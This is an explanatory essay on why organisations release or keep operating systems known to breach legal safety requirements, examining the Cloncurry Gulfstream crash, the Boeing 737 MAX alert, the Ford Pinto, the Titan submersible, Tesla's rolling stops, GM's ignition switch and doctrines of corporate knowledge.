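# Releasing systems known to fail legal safety requirements: organisational causes, release gates and AI

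## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Organisations sometimes put a system into service, or keep it there, when people inside them know that it fails a legal safety requirement. The system may be an aircraft, a car, a medical device, a chemical plant or a piece of software. These cases differ from accidents caused by a fault nobody had noticed, and from decisions to take risks that no rule covers. Accident investigators, sociologists, economists and lawyers have studied why organisations release or keep using such systems, mostly in transport, spaceflight and heavy industry. Since 2025 the question has also applied to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), some of which now have legal safety duties.

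### The aircraft lost near Cloncurry

On 4 November 2023 a twin-engine Gulfstream 695A crashed 55 km south-east of Cloncurry Airport in Queensland, killing the pilot and two camera operators. AGAIR, an Australian aerial firefighting company, was flying it for the state fire service to map fires from 28,000 ft with a thermal camera. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *Pilot incapacitation, loss of control and collision with terrain involving Gulfstream 695A* (2025), concluded that the pilot was almost certainly short of oxygen, probably because of a cabin pressure fault the company had long known about.

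Aircraft that fly above about 10,000 ft normally pump air into the cabin. "Cabin altitude" is the height at which the outside air is as thin as the air in the cabin. The 695A can keep cabin pressure up to 6.8 psi above the pressure outside. On this aircraft, the difference intermittently stuck at about 2 psi, which at 28,000 ft gives a cabin altitude of 19,000 ft or more. The ATSB estimates that a person without extra oxygen at that cabin altitude may have as little as 18 minutes of useful consciousness. Lack of oxygen (hypoxia) also dulls judgement, so people usually don't notice they have it.

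Australian law required pilots to use supplemental oxygen whenever the cabin altitude reached 14,000 ft, and for any stretch of more than 30 minutes between 12,500 and 14,000 ft. The aircraft had to carry enough oxygen for this. Its single cylinder could supply three people for about 29 minutes, because the manufacturer had meant it for an emergency descent. An operator or crew who found a defect also had to record it on the maintenance release, a document that travels with the aircraft. Nobody could then fly the aircraft until someone had formally cleared or deferred the defect.

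None of this grounded the aircraft, which AGAIR could lawfully have flown unpressurised at a lower level. Its draft procedures allowed scanning from as low as 5,000 ft, but flying higher covered more ground per pass and burned less fuel. In *Pilot hypoxic due to known pressurisation defect before fire surveillance aircraft accident* (2025), the ATSB's chief commissioner described the practice as using emergency equipment "in order to continue a commercial activity".

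In emails that investigators collected, the pilot told the chief operating officer on 16 October 2023 that the pressure had stuck "again", that the trip required flying at 28,000 ft, and that the crew had "used a bit of Oxygen". The chief operating officer replied about how to refill the cylinder. Six days later the pilot wrote again and copied in the head of flying operations, who was also the owner, the chief executive and the person in charge of airworthiness. By then the pilot and one camera operator had had symptoms. The pilot explained that when the fault appeared on a high flight, they generally spent around 90 minutes at a cabin altitude of 19,000 ft, and that the risk "should not be normalised". The head of flying operations thanked them both for "keeping it going over the last few weeks".

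Managers tried to fix the problem. The head of flying operations asked a supplier about portable oxygen on the day of that second email and requested a set on 31 October, but it had not arrived when the aircraft crashed. On 27 October the chief operating officer flew the aircraft at a cabin altitude of about 19,000 ft, silenced the warning and filmed the gauges. He sent the video to the maintenance firm with a text that ended "got the job done". The firm tested the air valves, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service on 1 November.

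Early in the last flight, the pilot descended to 15,000 ft for about six minutes and then climbed back. The pilot had done this on earlier flights to manage hypoxia. Controllers later lost radio contact for over an hour, suspected hypoxia, and telephoned the head of flying operations about 37 minutes before the crash. The head of flying operations did not mention the fault. By then the pilot had reported normal operations, and the controllers stood down. The head of flying operations later told investigators that it had not occurred to them to mention the fault.

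The ATSB found that managers, through "inaction, encouragement and, in some instances direct involvement", had permitted flights at an excessive cabin altitude. At least eight current or former staff knew of the pressure problem, and at least four knew that crews were flying at height despite it. Nobody had told the safety manager. The head of flying operations said they had taken the second email as hypothetical. The investigators were not persuaded, because they thought a manager reading it that way would surely have told the pilot not to do it. The head of flying operations also said they had handed daily control of these flights to the chief operating officer. After publication, the chief executive told Shepparton News that AGAIR had accepted all the safety recommendations and had already carried out many.

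### Four elements

A case falls within this subject if it has four elements: a binding requirement, a failure to meet it, knowledge of the failure, and a decision to release the system or keep using it. Cloncurry has all four, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The oxygen rule and the duty to record defects were legal requirements. But the law did not yet require AGAIR to have an approved safety management system or a safety manager, so failing to tell the safety manager was bad management, though perhaps not a breach of aviation law.

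The film of 27 October is about the best evidence there could be of the failure itself. The evidence for the accident flight is weaker because the aircraft carried no flight data recorder. The ATSB had to infer the cabin altitude from the unexplained descent, the pilot's slowing speech and the history of the fault. It found that the system "probably" did not hold the required pressure.

A knowing breach requires awareness of both the requirement and the failure to meet it. The emails prove that managers had been told about the fault and the high cabin altitude, but they discuss only risk and refilling and never mention the oxygen rule. The head of flying operations presumably knew the rule, since the operations manual made that person responsible for legal compliance, but this is an inference.

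A decision to carry on can consist entirely of small acts. In this case, they were continuing a climb in the hope that the system would correct itself, replying about refilling a cylinder, and giving a friendly thank-you. There was no meeting at which anyone chose to break the law.

### Release, gate and waiver

*Release* is the decision to move a system from development into use by other people, or into a position where it can affect them. *Continued operation* means keeping a system in use after learning that it fails a requirement. Cloncurry is mainly a case of continued operation, although each return from the workshop was also a small release.

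A *release gate* is a point that a system may not pass until someone shows that it meets named criteria or someone grants a formal exception. That exception is a *waiver*, a recorded decision by an authorised person to accept a system that falls short. In aviation, the maintenance release works as a gate, because a defect written on it grounds the aircraft. Deferring the defect works as a waiver, and so does a minimum equipment list, which sets out in advance what may be broken and under what limits the aircraft may still fly. The regulator had approved such a list for this aircraft, but in the name of a different AGAIR company, so the operator could not use it.

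The release gate at AGAIR depended on someone recording the defect. Since 2014 the aircraft's maintenance releases had contained only one pressurisation entry, for a seal that came loose in flight in August 2020. In *Aircraft defects not recorded*, the ATSB judged that the company had likely routinely flown its aircraft with unrecorded defects. The ATSB closed that issue after AGAIR brought in outside airworthiness managers. A second, internal check also failed. On 2 November the pilot filled in a risk assessment for the flight of 16 October, which included oxygen use, and it scored as normal operations. The head of flying operations approved it on 6 November, two days after the crash.

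In AI, the organisation deciding whether to release a system is usually a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as models that write, program and carry out long tasks across many fields. Laws often identify these companies by how much computing power they use in training. Since 2025, legislators in the European Union and California have placed binding safety duties on them, out of concern that their models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape their developers' control. Release usually means giving customers access to a model, but using a model inside the company can also put outsiders at risk.

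### Who can establish that someone knew

Several kinds of body may examine the same events, and what they can establish about knowledge varies a good deal.

A safety investigation looks for causes so that others can avoid them. The ATSB's function does not include apportioning blame or determining liability, and it does not investigate for the purpose of criminal or regulatory action. It grades its conclusions with words like "probably" and "almost certainly". Its reports can be excellent evidence of what people were told and when, but they do not give a legal verdict on anyone's state of mind. People can easily overstate the findings when they retell them. FlightGlobal wrote in *Fatal hypoxia crash* that the company "deliberately allowed" the flights, a stronger claim than the ATSB's "permitted".

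A public inquiry, often led by a serving or retired judge, can examine culture, purchasing and command, and can criticise people and institutions by name, but it cannot convict anyone. After an Australian Army Taipan helicopter flew into the sea in July 2023, killing four, Margaret McMurdo, a former Court of Appeal president, led an inquiry for the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force. *Inquiry Finds Fatigue, Toxic Culture, Flawed Software Caused Fatal Taipan Crash*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports her finding that the army had effectively ignored test pilots who warned that new night-vision helmet software posed an unacceptable risk. That finding concerns what the army knew and leaves other elements of a legal case open. The inquiry could not conclusively prove that the software caused the crash, as HeadTopics reported in *Taipon Helicopter Crash Inquiry Reveals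 Critical Safety Failures and Fatigue*, and ignoring a warning is not automatically a breach of law.

A regulator's enforcement action concerns whether someone broke a rule and what the consequences should be for their licence or finances. The regulator often does not have to prove knowledge, and in a contested civil case the usual test is whether the breach is more likely than not. In January 2024 Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) inspected AGAIR and issued a safety alert over known but unrecorded defects, along with five findings of breach. These steps fell short of enforcement, which for CASA means using legal powers to change what an operator may do.

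Two CASA inspectors had already spent a day at AGAIR in 2019, after a pilot complained that the company was deferring repairs that affected safety. They looked at one aircraft's current maintenance release, found no safety-of-flight defects on it, and did not compare older releases with the logbooks, which were at another site. When the ATSB later made that comparison, it found about ten repairs of faults that pilots could have noticed in flight. All but one were minor, and the ATSB doubted that they would have given CASA enough to act on.

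In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove a charge against a particular person or company beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction for an offence that requires knowledge or recklessness is the strongest finding of knowledge available, because the court has to decide what the defendant actually had in mind. Many safety offences require neither, so a conviction for one of them may not show what the defendant knew. An acquittal shows only that the prosecution did not prove its case. The ATSB's finding that the Cloncurry pilot "probably knowingly continued the flight" would not meet the criminal standard of proof.

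### What investigations leave out

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from releases that ended badly. Investigators choose which cases to investigate partly by how much safety benefit they expect. For example, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Loss of control* records that the bureau did not investigate a November 2025 accident at Camden Airport in New South Wales, in which an aircraft landed hard and ran off the runway but nobody was hurt.

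A little notation makes the gap plain. Let $K$ stand for a knowing breach and $H$ for serious harm. Investigations give some idea of $P(K \mid H)$, the share of harmful events that involved a knowing breach. To learn how dangerous a knowing breach is, one needs $P(H \mid K)$, the share of knowing breaches that end in harm. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(H \mid K) = \frac{P(K \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(K)}$$

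The missing quantity is $P(K)$, how often organisations knowingly break safety rules. Those that are not caught have little reason to report it.

The Cloncurry accident shows how hard the counting is even for one aircraft. The ATSB searched the tracking data for 132 earlier flights and found eight with the same kind of unexplained descent, seven by the accident pilot and one by the chief operating officer. All eight landed safely. Nobody would have searched the data if the accident flight had landed safely too, so these figures don't show that one such flight in nine is fatal. Eight is probably an undercount, because the filmed flight of 27 October is not among them.

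Much the same happened after a Cessna crashed near Goolwa in South Australia. The instructor had likely put the plane into a spin on purpose, although it was not approved for spins. UA.News, relaying ABC News in *ATSB links Cessna crash to likely spin near Goolwa*, reported that investigators then found the instructor had done at least six earlier spins over three years. Other pilots knew about these but were reluctant to report them.

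The gap affects explanations as well as rates. Even if investigators find schedule pressure in every disaster they examine, they cannot tell from disasters alone whether it is just as common in releases that did no harm. Researchers could find some of the missing cases by comparing maintenance releases with logbooks for aircraft that have never crashed, but only where someone recorded the repair.

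## When a safety requirement is legally binding and when it is unmet

Even with access to every logbook, nobody could count knowing breaches without first deciding what counts as a requirement and what counts as failing it. This was fairly easy at Cloncurry, because Australian law set the oxygen rule in feet and minutes. Many famous cases are harder. For example, the Ford Pinto, probably the best known, met the rule that people usually assume it broke.

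A *mandated requirement* is a safety condition that a system or its maker must meet under a law, regulation or licence. A public authority or court must be able to enforce it against the specific organisation, for the specific system, on the relevant date. A traffic law that binds drivers may not bind carmakers, and a crash standard that takes effect in 1976 does not apply to a car sold in 1971.

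### Where requirements come from

| Source | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | A small US submersible with even one paying passenger needs a Coast Guard inspection |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it | An airliner's design must minimise the danger from flying engine fragments |
| Approved design | The manufacturer, with the regulator's consent | A warning message on the Boeing 737 MAX flight display |
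| Licence condition | The regulator | A depth limit on a submersible's certificate |
| Technical standard named in law | A standards body writes it, but lawmakers or an agency decide whether it binds | An engineering society's pressure-vessel code, where a regulation cites it |
| Company's own rule that a statute makes binding | The company, within the statute's limits | The safety framework that a frontier AI developer must publish and follow under California's SB 53 |

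The order roughly follows legal rank, except that a technical standard takes the rank of whatever law cites it. Rank matters when two texts conflict. In July 1993 the US Coast Guard issued a circular that treated passenger submersibles carrying six or fewer passengers as "uninspected" vessels. That December a new statute changed the definition so that one paying passenger was enough to require inspection, and anyone relying on the circular alone would then have got the law wrong. The Coast Guard never updated the circular, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), its report on a vessel that imploded on the way to the wreck of the Titanic.

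Circulars of this kind are guidance, and the Coast Guard describes them as lacking the force of law. Guidance can still matter a great deal to safety. For example, the 1993 circular recommended keeping rescue equipment ready that could reach the submersible, and the Titan's operator regularly failed to do this. Conversely, a binding requirement can concern something the regulator considers unnecessary.

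### Deciding that a requirement is unmet

Some rules set a number that a system can be measured against, but others call for judgement, and then it matters whose judgement the law recognises. US regulations say that designers must take precautions to "minimize" the hazard if an engine breaks up and throws out fragments. On the 737 MAX, fragments could hit the cable that moves the rudder. In 2016 managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree, and in January 2017 an expert panel decided that the proposal fell below the legal minimum. The responsible manager replied that everyone had followed the rules, and the FAA found the aircraft compliant. In its final report on the 737 MAX, the House Transportation Committee counted 18 FAA officials who had recommended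 otherwise.

Those 18 may well have been right about the engineering. But a manufacturer that holds a compliance finding it got without misleading anyone is in a different position from one that knows it has none. The aircraft counts as compliant unless a court or a later administrator rejects the finding.

Whether a requirement is unmet also depends on when it applies. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings for its 787 without a layer of copper foil that protected against lightning, before the FAA had approved the change. Ali Bahrami, then head of aviation safety at the FAA, told the committee that manufacturers could build whatever they liked but could not deliver it without approval. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change in February 2019, but FAA managers reversed the decision a week later, and Boeing delivered none of the altered aircraft before the reversal. One FAA official suspected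 that Boeing had built the wings early to make refusal expensive. Even if so, the requirement applied at delivery, and Boeing had approval by then.

### Lawful exceptions

A waiver leaves the rule in place, as when NASA waived its own rule on backup seals for a joint in the space shuttle's boosters. An exemption takes an organisation or a class of systems out of the rule altogether, but it depends on the facts on which the agency granted it. The Coast Guard, for instance, designated two earlier submersibles from the Titan's operator, OceanGate, as oceanographic research vessels, but according to the NTSB, OceanGate took paying clients aboard both.

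A regulator makes a finding of equivalent safety when it accepts that a system achieves the purpose of a rule by other means, and the requirement then counts as met. The Coast Guard takes this approach with submersibles because it has no inspection standards written for their design. It adapts its rules for surface ships and aims for the same level of safety. A deferred repair is narrower because it covers only a particular broken part, usually for a limited time, as under the minimum equipment list that AGAIR could not use.

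An organisation can also design a system, or arrange its business, so that the rule never applies. This is often lawful. The American submersible industry seems to have done this on a large scale after 1993. Until then, tourist submersibles had made up 37% of those built since 1960. Their share then fell below a fifth, while a category called "other" grew from almost nothing to 68%. A representative of the Marine Technology Society, which keeps these figures, told investigators that every manufacturer of small submersibles had defined its vehicles as "not tourist subs".

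An organisation seeking a waiver, an exemption or an equivalence finding has to tell someone in authority what is wrong or unusual about its system. Even a deferred repair relies on approved limits. But an organisation can avoid a requirement without anyone's consent, so an accident may happen before anyone checks whether the label matches the facts.

### The 737 MAX alert

The 737 MAX has sensors on both sides that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing included a standard "AOA Disagree" message, which should appear when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. It also sold an optional dial showing the angle, which fewer than 20% of the aircraft had.

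The failure began as a mistake in July 2015, when Boeing's supplier, Rockwell Collins, corrected a different display fault by making the software check for the dial before it showed the message. Boeing tested and accepted the correction, and apparently nobody there noticed that the message would now work only on aircraft with the dial. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing discovered the error that August, three months after airlines started carrying passengers on the aircraft.

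Boeing then reviewed the problem, decided that the missing message did not reduce safety, and put off the repair until a software update planned for 2020. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In October 2017 another employee wrote that pilots needed a bulletin about "what they may be missing". Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described the message as working. Two months later Lion Air flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing told the FAA about the problem only after the crash. The House Transportation Committee estimated that airlines were by then flying about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

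The FAA had approved a design for the MAX that included the alert, so every MAX had to have a working one. In July 2019 the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, wrote to the committee that features in an approved design are mandatory "whether or not they are required for safety". The alert was therefore mandatory even though both Boeing and the FAA maintained that it was not critical to safety, and an FAA review board had concluded in February 2019 that its absence was not an unsafe condition.

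Boeing's decision looked a little like a waiver, because its staff had reviewed the problem, recorded the deferral in a certification document and obtained consent from someone with delegated authority. But according to Elwell, the requirement still applied to every aircraft, and the committee found that Boeing had knowingly delivered aircraft that did not match their approved design. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) records that the committee's majority staff wrote the report, so the finding is from a political body, not a court. Boeing said that it had deferred the repair appropriately and that its senior leaders learned of the fault only after the crash. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, conceded at a hearing that the alert "should have been implemented". The committee knew of no penalty from the FAA.

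Boeing's release of aircraft without a working alert was probably a knowing breach. There is excellent evidence that Boeing staff knew about the fault, but less that they knew it was a *legal* failure, because the review that the committee describes was about whether the aircraft was safe and whether the repair could wait. Indonesian investigators concluded that the alert's absence had left the crew in the Lion Air accident less aware of their situation, and a working alert might have revealed the faulty sensor before the flight.

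### The Ford Pinto

In the familiar version of the Pinto story, Ford knew that the car's fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision, calculated that paying for deaths would be cheaper than a repair, and sold the car anyway. Mark Dowie's article "Pinto Madness" made the case famous in 1977. In 1980, Epstein described how, before Ford's criminal trial in Indiana, accusations spread that the company had rushed to build a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000, and that its own tests had exposed the fuel tank problem.

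Gary Schwartz, a product liability specialist at UCLA, re-examined the Pinto case in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). The federal fuel-system standard in force when the Pinto went on sale required a frontal crash test. A rear-impact test became binding only with the 1977 models, so earlier Pintos broke no federal crash standard by failing in rear-end collisions. The number of deaths was also far below popular estimates. WardsAuto, correcting an earlier column, reported Schwartz's conclusion that it was not in the thousands.

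Ford prepared its notorious cost-benefit memo in 1973, after the Pinto had gone on sale, for the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The memo compared the costs and benefits of a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, for American vehicles in general, using NHTSA's own estimate of what a death costs society. It did not weigh the Pinto's rear-end fires against lawsuits. People may still find it ugly to price deaths this way, but regulators routinely do so when deciding whether a rule is worth its cost.

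None of this shows that the Pinto was a good design. The blog Automobile and American Life (2016) describes it as not exceptionally safe but not an outlier for its time, which is about right. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980. A year later a California appeal court held the company responsible in a civil case, and Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022) say the courts recognised a callous disregard for public safety. A company can lose a product liability case over a car that met every federal standard, because the standards set a minimum and the court asks whether the design was acceptable.

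US law also requires carmakers to recall vehicles with safety defects, even if no specific standard covers the defect. Ford recalled the Pinto in 1978 under pressure from NHTSA. Calling the case a knowing breach would therefore require evidence that Ford recognised a defect that required a recall and failed to act. This accusation is narrower than the popular one, and the 1973 memo does little to support it.

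### The Titan submersible

OceanGate charged clients to visit the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed at a depth of about 3,346 metres, killing all five people aboard. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), no flag state or recognised organisation had registered, certified, inspected or classed the vessel. ("Classing" means that a specialist society has checked a vessel against its technical rules.)

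The Coast Guard says US law required the Titan to be inspected, although people often say it fell into a legal gap. The Titan was a US vessel because OceanGate was an American company and had not registered it under any other flag. It needed inspection because it carried passengers for hire.

OceanGate called its clients "mission specialists" and gave them tasks. This could have done little to make them crew, because US law defines a crew member as someone the operator pays for work on board and who has not paid for the trip. The company also called the Titan "experimental", although the Coast Guard has no such category. The Salina Post (2025) reported that former clients and employees told investigators that people had joined purely for the ride. OceanGate therefore tried to avoid the requirements and failed, at least on the Coast Guard's reading. The NTSB does not rule on violations, though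 it noted OceanGate's "intent to avoid safety oversight". No court has decided the point, and the statute under which the Coast Guard investigated largely bars the use of its report as evidence in civil cases.

There is good evidence that OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, knew about the legal problem. The Coast Guard found that the company had received many warnings about the vessel's classification, including one to Rush from a Coast Guard reserve officer in 2017. If Rush had survived, the Coast Guard's investigation board would have referred the case to the Department of Justice.

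The Titan case is good evidence that OceanGate knowingly failed to get the vessel inspected, but much weaker evidence that anyone knowingly dived in a hull they believed would fail. Two scale models had failed at less than 3,000 metres. OceanGate then changed its manufacturing method and built the full-size hull without testing a new model. On 15 July 2022, as the Titan was surfacing from its 80th dive, those aboard heard a loud bang, and sensors recorded a sudden change in how the hull was straining. The change was visible when the NTSB plotted the readings against depth, but OceanGate had plotted them against time, which made it hard to compare dives. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate did not know the hull's actual strength and failed to recognise that it needed to retire the vessel at once.

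A legal safety requirement still applies when it is weakly enforced. The Titan operated from St John's in Newfoundland, and the authorities had chances to enforce the rules. Several Canadian government bodies knew some of the facts, but *Canada Missed Chances to Inspect Titan Before Fatal Implosion* reports that Yoan Marier, who chairs Canada's Transportation Safety Board, said nobody was responsible for "connecting the dots".

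### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla began giving some owners a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which drives the car while a human supervises. Its "rolling stop" function let the car pass through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Seven conditions had to be met first, according to Hill (2022). In January 2022 Tesla filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) with NHTSA, covering 53,822 vehicles. Tesla estimated that 100% of them had the defect, which makes sense because the function was deliberate. The Brake Report quotes the filing's description of the function as "designed to allow" rolling stops.

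So Tesla knew what the car would do, but it is less clear that Tesla itself was breaking a requirement. Rolling through a stop sign violates most state laws, as Green Car Reports pointed out, but those laws apply to the driver, and Tesla's system left a human driver in charge. No federal standard required a car's software to stop at stop signs. Tesla did have the same duty as Ford to recall a vehicle with a safety defect, but that duty depends on a judgement about risk. NHTSA (2022) stated that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash, while Tesla had no reports of crashes or injuries from the function.

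In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, Tesla describes the recall as "proactive" and says it expected to start switching the function off remotely in early February 2022. On this evidence, Tesla deliberately built a car that would help its owner break traffic law. That is bad, but showing a knowing breach would also require evidence that Tesla had recognised a safety defect before January 2022 and delayed the recall.

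A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles, and the problems regulators listed again included failing to stop completely at stop signs (Fortune, 2023). By then Tesla must have known that NHTSA regarded this as a safety matter. Someone would still have to show when Tesla learned that the updated software was failing to stop completely.

### Whether breaking a rule matters if the system is safe

Meeting every rule does not make a system safe, so one could object to focusing on legal requirements. The 737 MAX is an example. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both MAX crashes. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The House report called Boeing's silence about this inexcusable, but accepted that Boeing "was not required to share this information",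 in a passage quoted by Business Jet Traveler. Boeing therefore broke a rule over a message that the regulator thought unnecessary, but by the committee's account was free to withhold a far more important test result.

The objection is right that legal breaches are a poor guide to which systems are most likely to kill people, and that an organisation that manages only its compliance will miss hazards no rule covers. But rules also let people rely on things they cannot check. A pilot cannot test the display software before each flight, and reads the manual on the assumption that the aircraft matches it. When a company knowingly breaks the rule, everyone else keeps making that assumption, and only the company knows it is false. The Pinto's buyers also faced a risk they did not understand, but anyone could look up the federal standard and see that it had no rear-impact test.

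This reply is weaker for requirements that nobody relies on, and regulators do keep some pointless ones. Even then, an organisation can ask the regulator to change the rule. If Boeing thought in 2017 that the alert was unnecessary, it could have asked the FAA to approve a design without it and corrected the manual. Most aircraft would still have lacked the alert, but pilots would have known not to expect it.

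## What it means for an organisation to know

Boeing employees knew that the 737 MAX alert was faulty and that deliveries were continuing, but perhaps not that this was illegal. "The company knew" could refer to any of these three things, and people who disagree about whether a breach was knowing often use the phrase in different senses.

### The fact, the rule, the breach and the release

| What there is to know | Who is likely to know it | In the 737 MAX case |
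|---|---|---|
| The technical fact | A test engineer | The alert works only on aircraft with the optional dial |
| The requirement | A lawyer or certification specialist | Every aircraft must match its approved design |
| The breach | Someone who has put the fact and the requirement together | An aircraft without a working alert does not match |
| The release | A production or delivery manager | Boeing is still delivering the aircraft |

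In a large company, these four pieces can easily be split among four people. The engineer may never have read the regulation, and the lawyer may never have seen the test result. The pieces can stay separate without anyone hiding anything, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy.

Courts often require less than all four. In American and English criminal law, acting "knowingly" usually means knowing the facts, because ignorance of the law is rarely a defence. A company can therefore be guilty of a knowing offence even if nobody there had noticed that it was breaking a rule, so such a conviction does not prove a knowing breach. Some offences instead require "wilful" conduct, which in US law often means knowing that the conduct is illegal.

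### Does a company know what its employees know?

The argument that it does runs roughly like this:

1. A company can learn things only through the people who work for it.
2. When employees learn something in the course of their work, the company has learned it.
3. So if one employee knows the technical fact and another knows the requirement, the company knows both.
4. Anyone who knows both knows that the system breaks the requirement.
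5. So the company knows that the system breaks the requirement.

The first premise is nearly true, though a company's computers may log a fault that no employee reads. The second is ordinary agency law. Without it, a company could stay ignorant by leaving awkward facts with junior staff. Courts make exceptions, for example when an employee is stealing from the company and so doesn't report it.

The fourth premise is the weak one. It is plausible for one person with both facts in mind, although even one person can fail to connect them. It does not carry over to two people who have never spoken. If $F$ is the technical fact, $R$ the requirement and $B$ the breach, and $K_i$ means "person $i$ knows that", then

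$$K_{\text{engineer}}F \;\wedge\; K_{\text{lawyer}}R \;\wedge\; \big((F \wedge R) \rightarrow B\big)$$

can all be true while $K_iB$ is false for every person $i$ in the company. Logicians say that a group in this position has "distributed knowledge" of $B$, because its members would know $B$ if they pooled what they know. The argument therefore proves that the company could have found out by putting two people in a room. Legal systems disagree about whether that is enough.

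### Three legal doctrines

American federal law generally holds a company liable for a crime by any employee who was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If one such employee knew everything the crime requires, prosecutors can prove the company's knowledge through that employee alone.

*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading case on knowledge split between employees. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing over several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew from their work, so that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank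 on 31 counts. The appeal court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not benefit from doing so.

The main objection to this collective-knowledge doctrine is that it lets a court convict a company based on a state of mind that nobody in it had. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in "The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge" (1997) that later readers had made too much of the case, which they saw as being about a bank that had avoided learning what it should have. The appeal court in that case had also looked for separate evidence of wilfulness, such as indifference to the reporting duty. In 2010 a federal appeal court in Washington refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor, SAIC, had knowingly made false claims. Adding up what different employees knew seems a fair way to decide what a company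 should have acted on, but it is a poor way to establish dishonesty.

English courts traditionally took almost the opposite approach. Under the identification doctrine, a company has the guilty knowledge of the few people who are its "directing mind and will", usually its directors and anyone to whom they have fully handed over their powers. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf. The House of Lords decided that the shop's manager was too junior to count as Tesco, and the company escaped conviction.

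The doctrine works against small firms. AGAIR would be an easy case, because the pilot's second email reached its owner and chief executive. In a company with 100,000 employees, the directors may know nothing about any particular part, and the doctrine gives them a reason not to find out. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the test by making an organisation liable when a senior manager commits an economic crime, such as fraud, while acting within their authority, but this covers few safety offences. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained a clause extending the test to all crimes. Even the wider test requires one senior manager to have committed the whole offence, so it does little when knowledge is spread across four people.

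Wilful blindness is a doctrine about avoiding knowledge, and it applies to individuals as well as companies. Under the test the US Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not broaden a statute to cover it. He had a point, since someone who suspects a fact does not yet know it. The requirement of deliberate steps probably limits the doctrine's use in safety cases, because a company can fail to learn something simply by never assigning anyone to find out.

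US car safety law is stricter. In a 1980s case against General Motors (GM), a federal court held that a carmaker cannot avoid its recall duty by declining to decide whether a defect affects safety. Thirty years later, GM became the best-known example of why the rule is needed.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In early 2014 GM recalled about 2.6 million small cars, among them the Chevrolet Cobalt, because the ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade.

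According to his report, the engineer responsible for the switch approved it in 2002 even though it fell short of GM's specification for turning resistance. Reports of stalling followed. In 2004 and 2005 engineers classified the problem as one of "customer convenience", because a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car, though with more effort. They did not realise that the airbags would be off. Other people at GM knew that the airbags depended on the switch's position, because GM had designed them that way.

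Classifying the fault as a convenience problem did a lot of damage. A safety defect triggers a legal duty to recall, but GM could weigh a convenience problem against every other possible improvement. It sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that customers take heavy items off their key rings.

In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. GM investigators later looking into airbag failures could not understand why older cars had the problem and newer ones with apparently the same switch did not. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt compared an old switch with a newer one and found the difference. The engineer told Valukas that he did not remember approving the change.

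Several committees considered GM's ignition switch over the years, but nobody took responsibility for it. Employees described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan but nobody intends to carry it out, and the "GM salute", crossed arms with fingers pointing at other people. In a 2007 crash report, a Wisconsin state trooper had connected the switch with the failed airbags, and GM had a copy of the report in its files.

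On the collective-knowledge view, GM knew about the danger by 2007 at the latest and arguably from the start. In a settlement in September 2015, GM admitted that it had failed to tell the safety regulator about the defect from the spring of 2012 until February 2014. Carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Prosecutors presumably chose the later date of 2012 because particular people at GM understood by then that the switch could disable the airbags. GM forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, so no jury tested the evidence, and prosecutors charged no individuals.

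GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. Its compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, eventually accepted 124 death claims, though it required less proof than a court would have.

The evidence that GM knew is strong for 2012 to 2014. For the earlier years, it shows that the company had all the facts it needed but that no one had put them together. This is different from knowing, though it is arguably worse management.

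### Knowing the rate but not the moment

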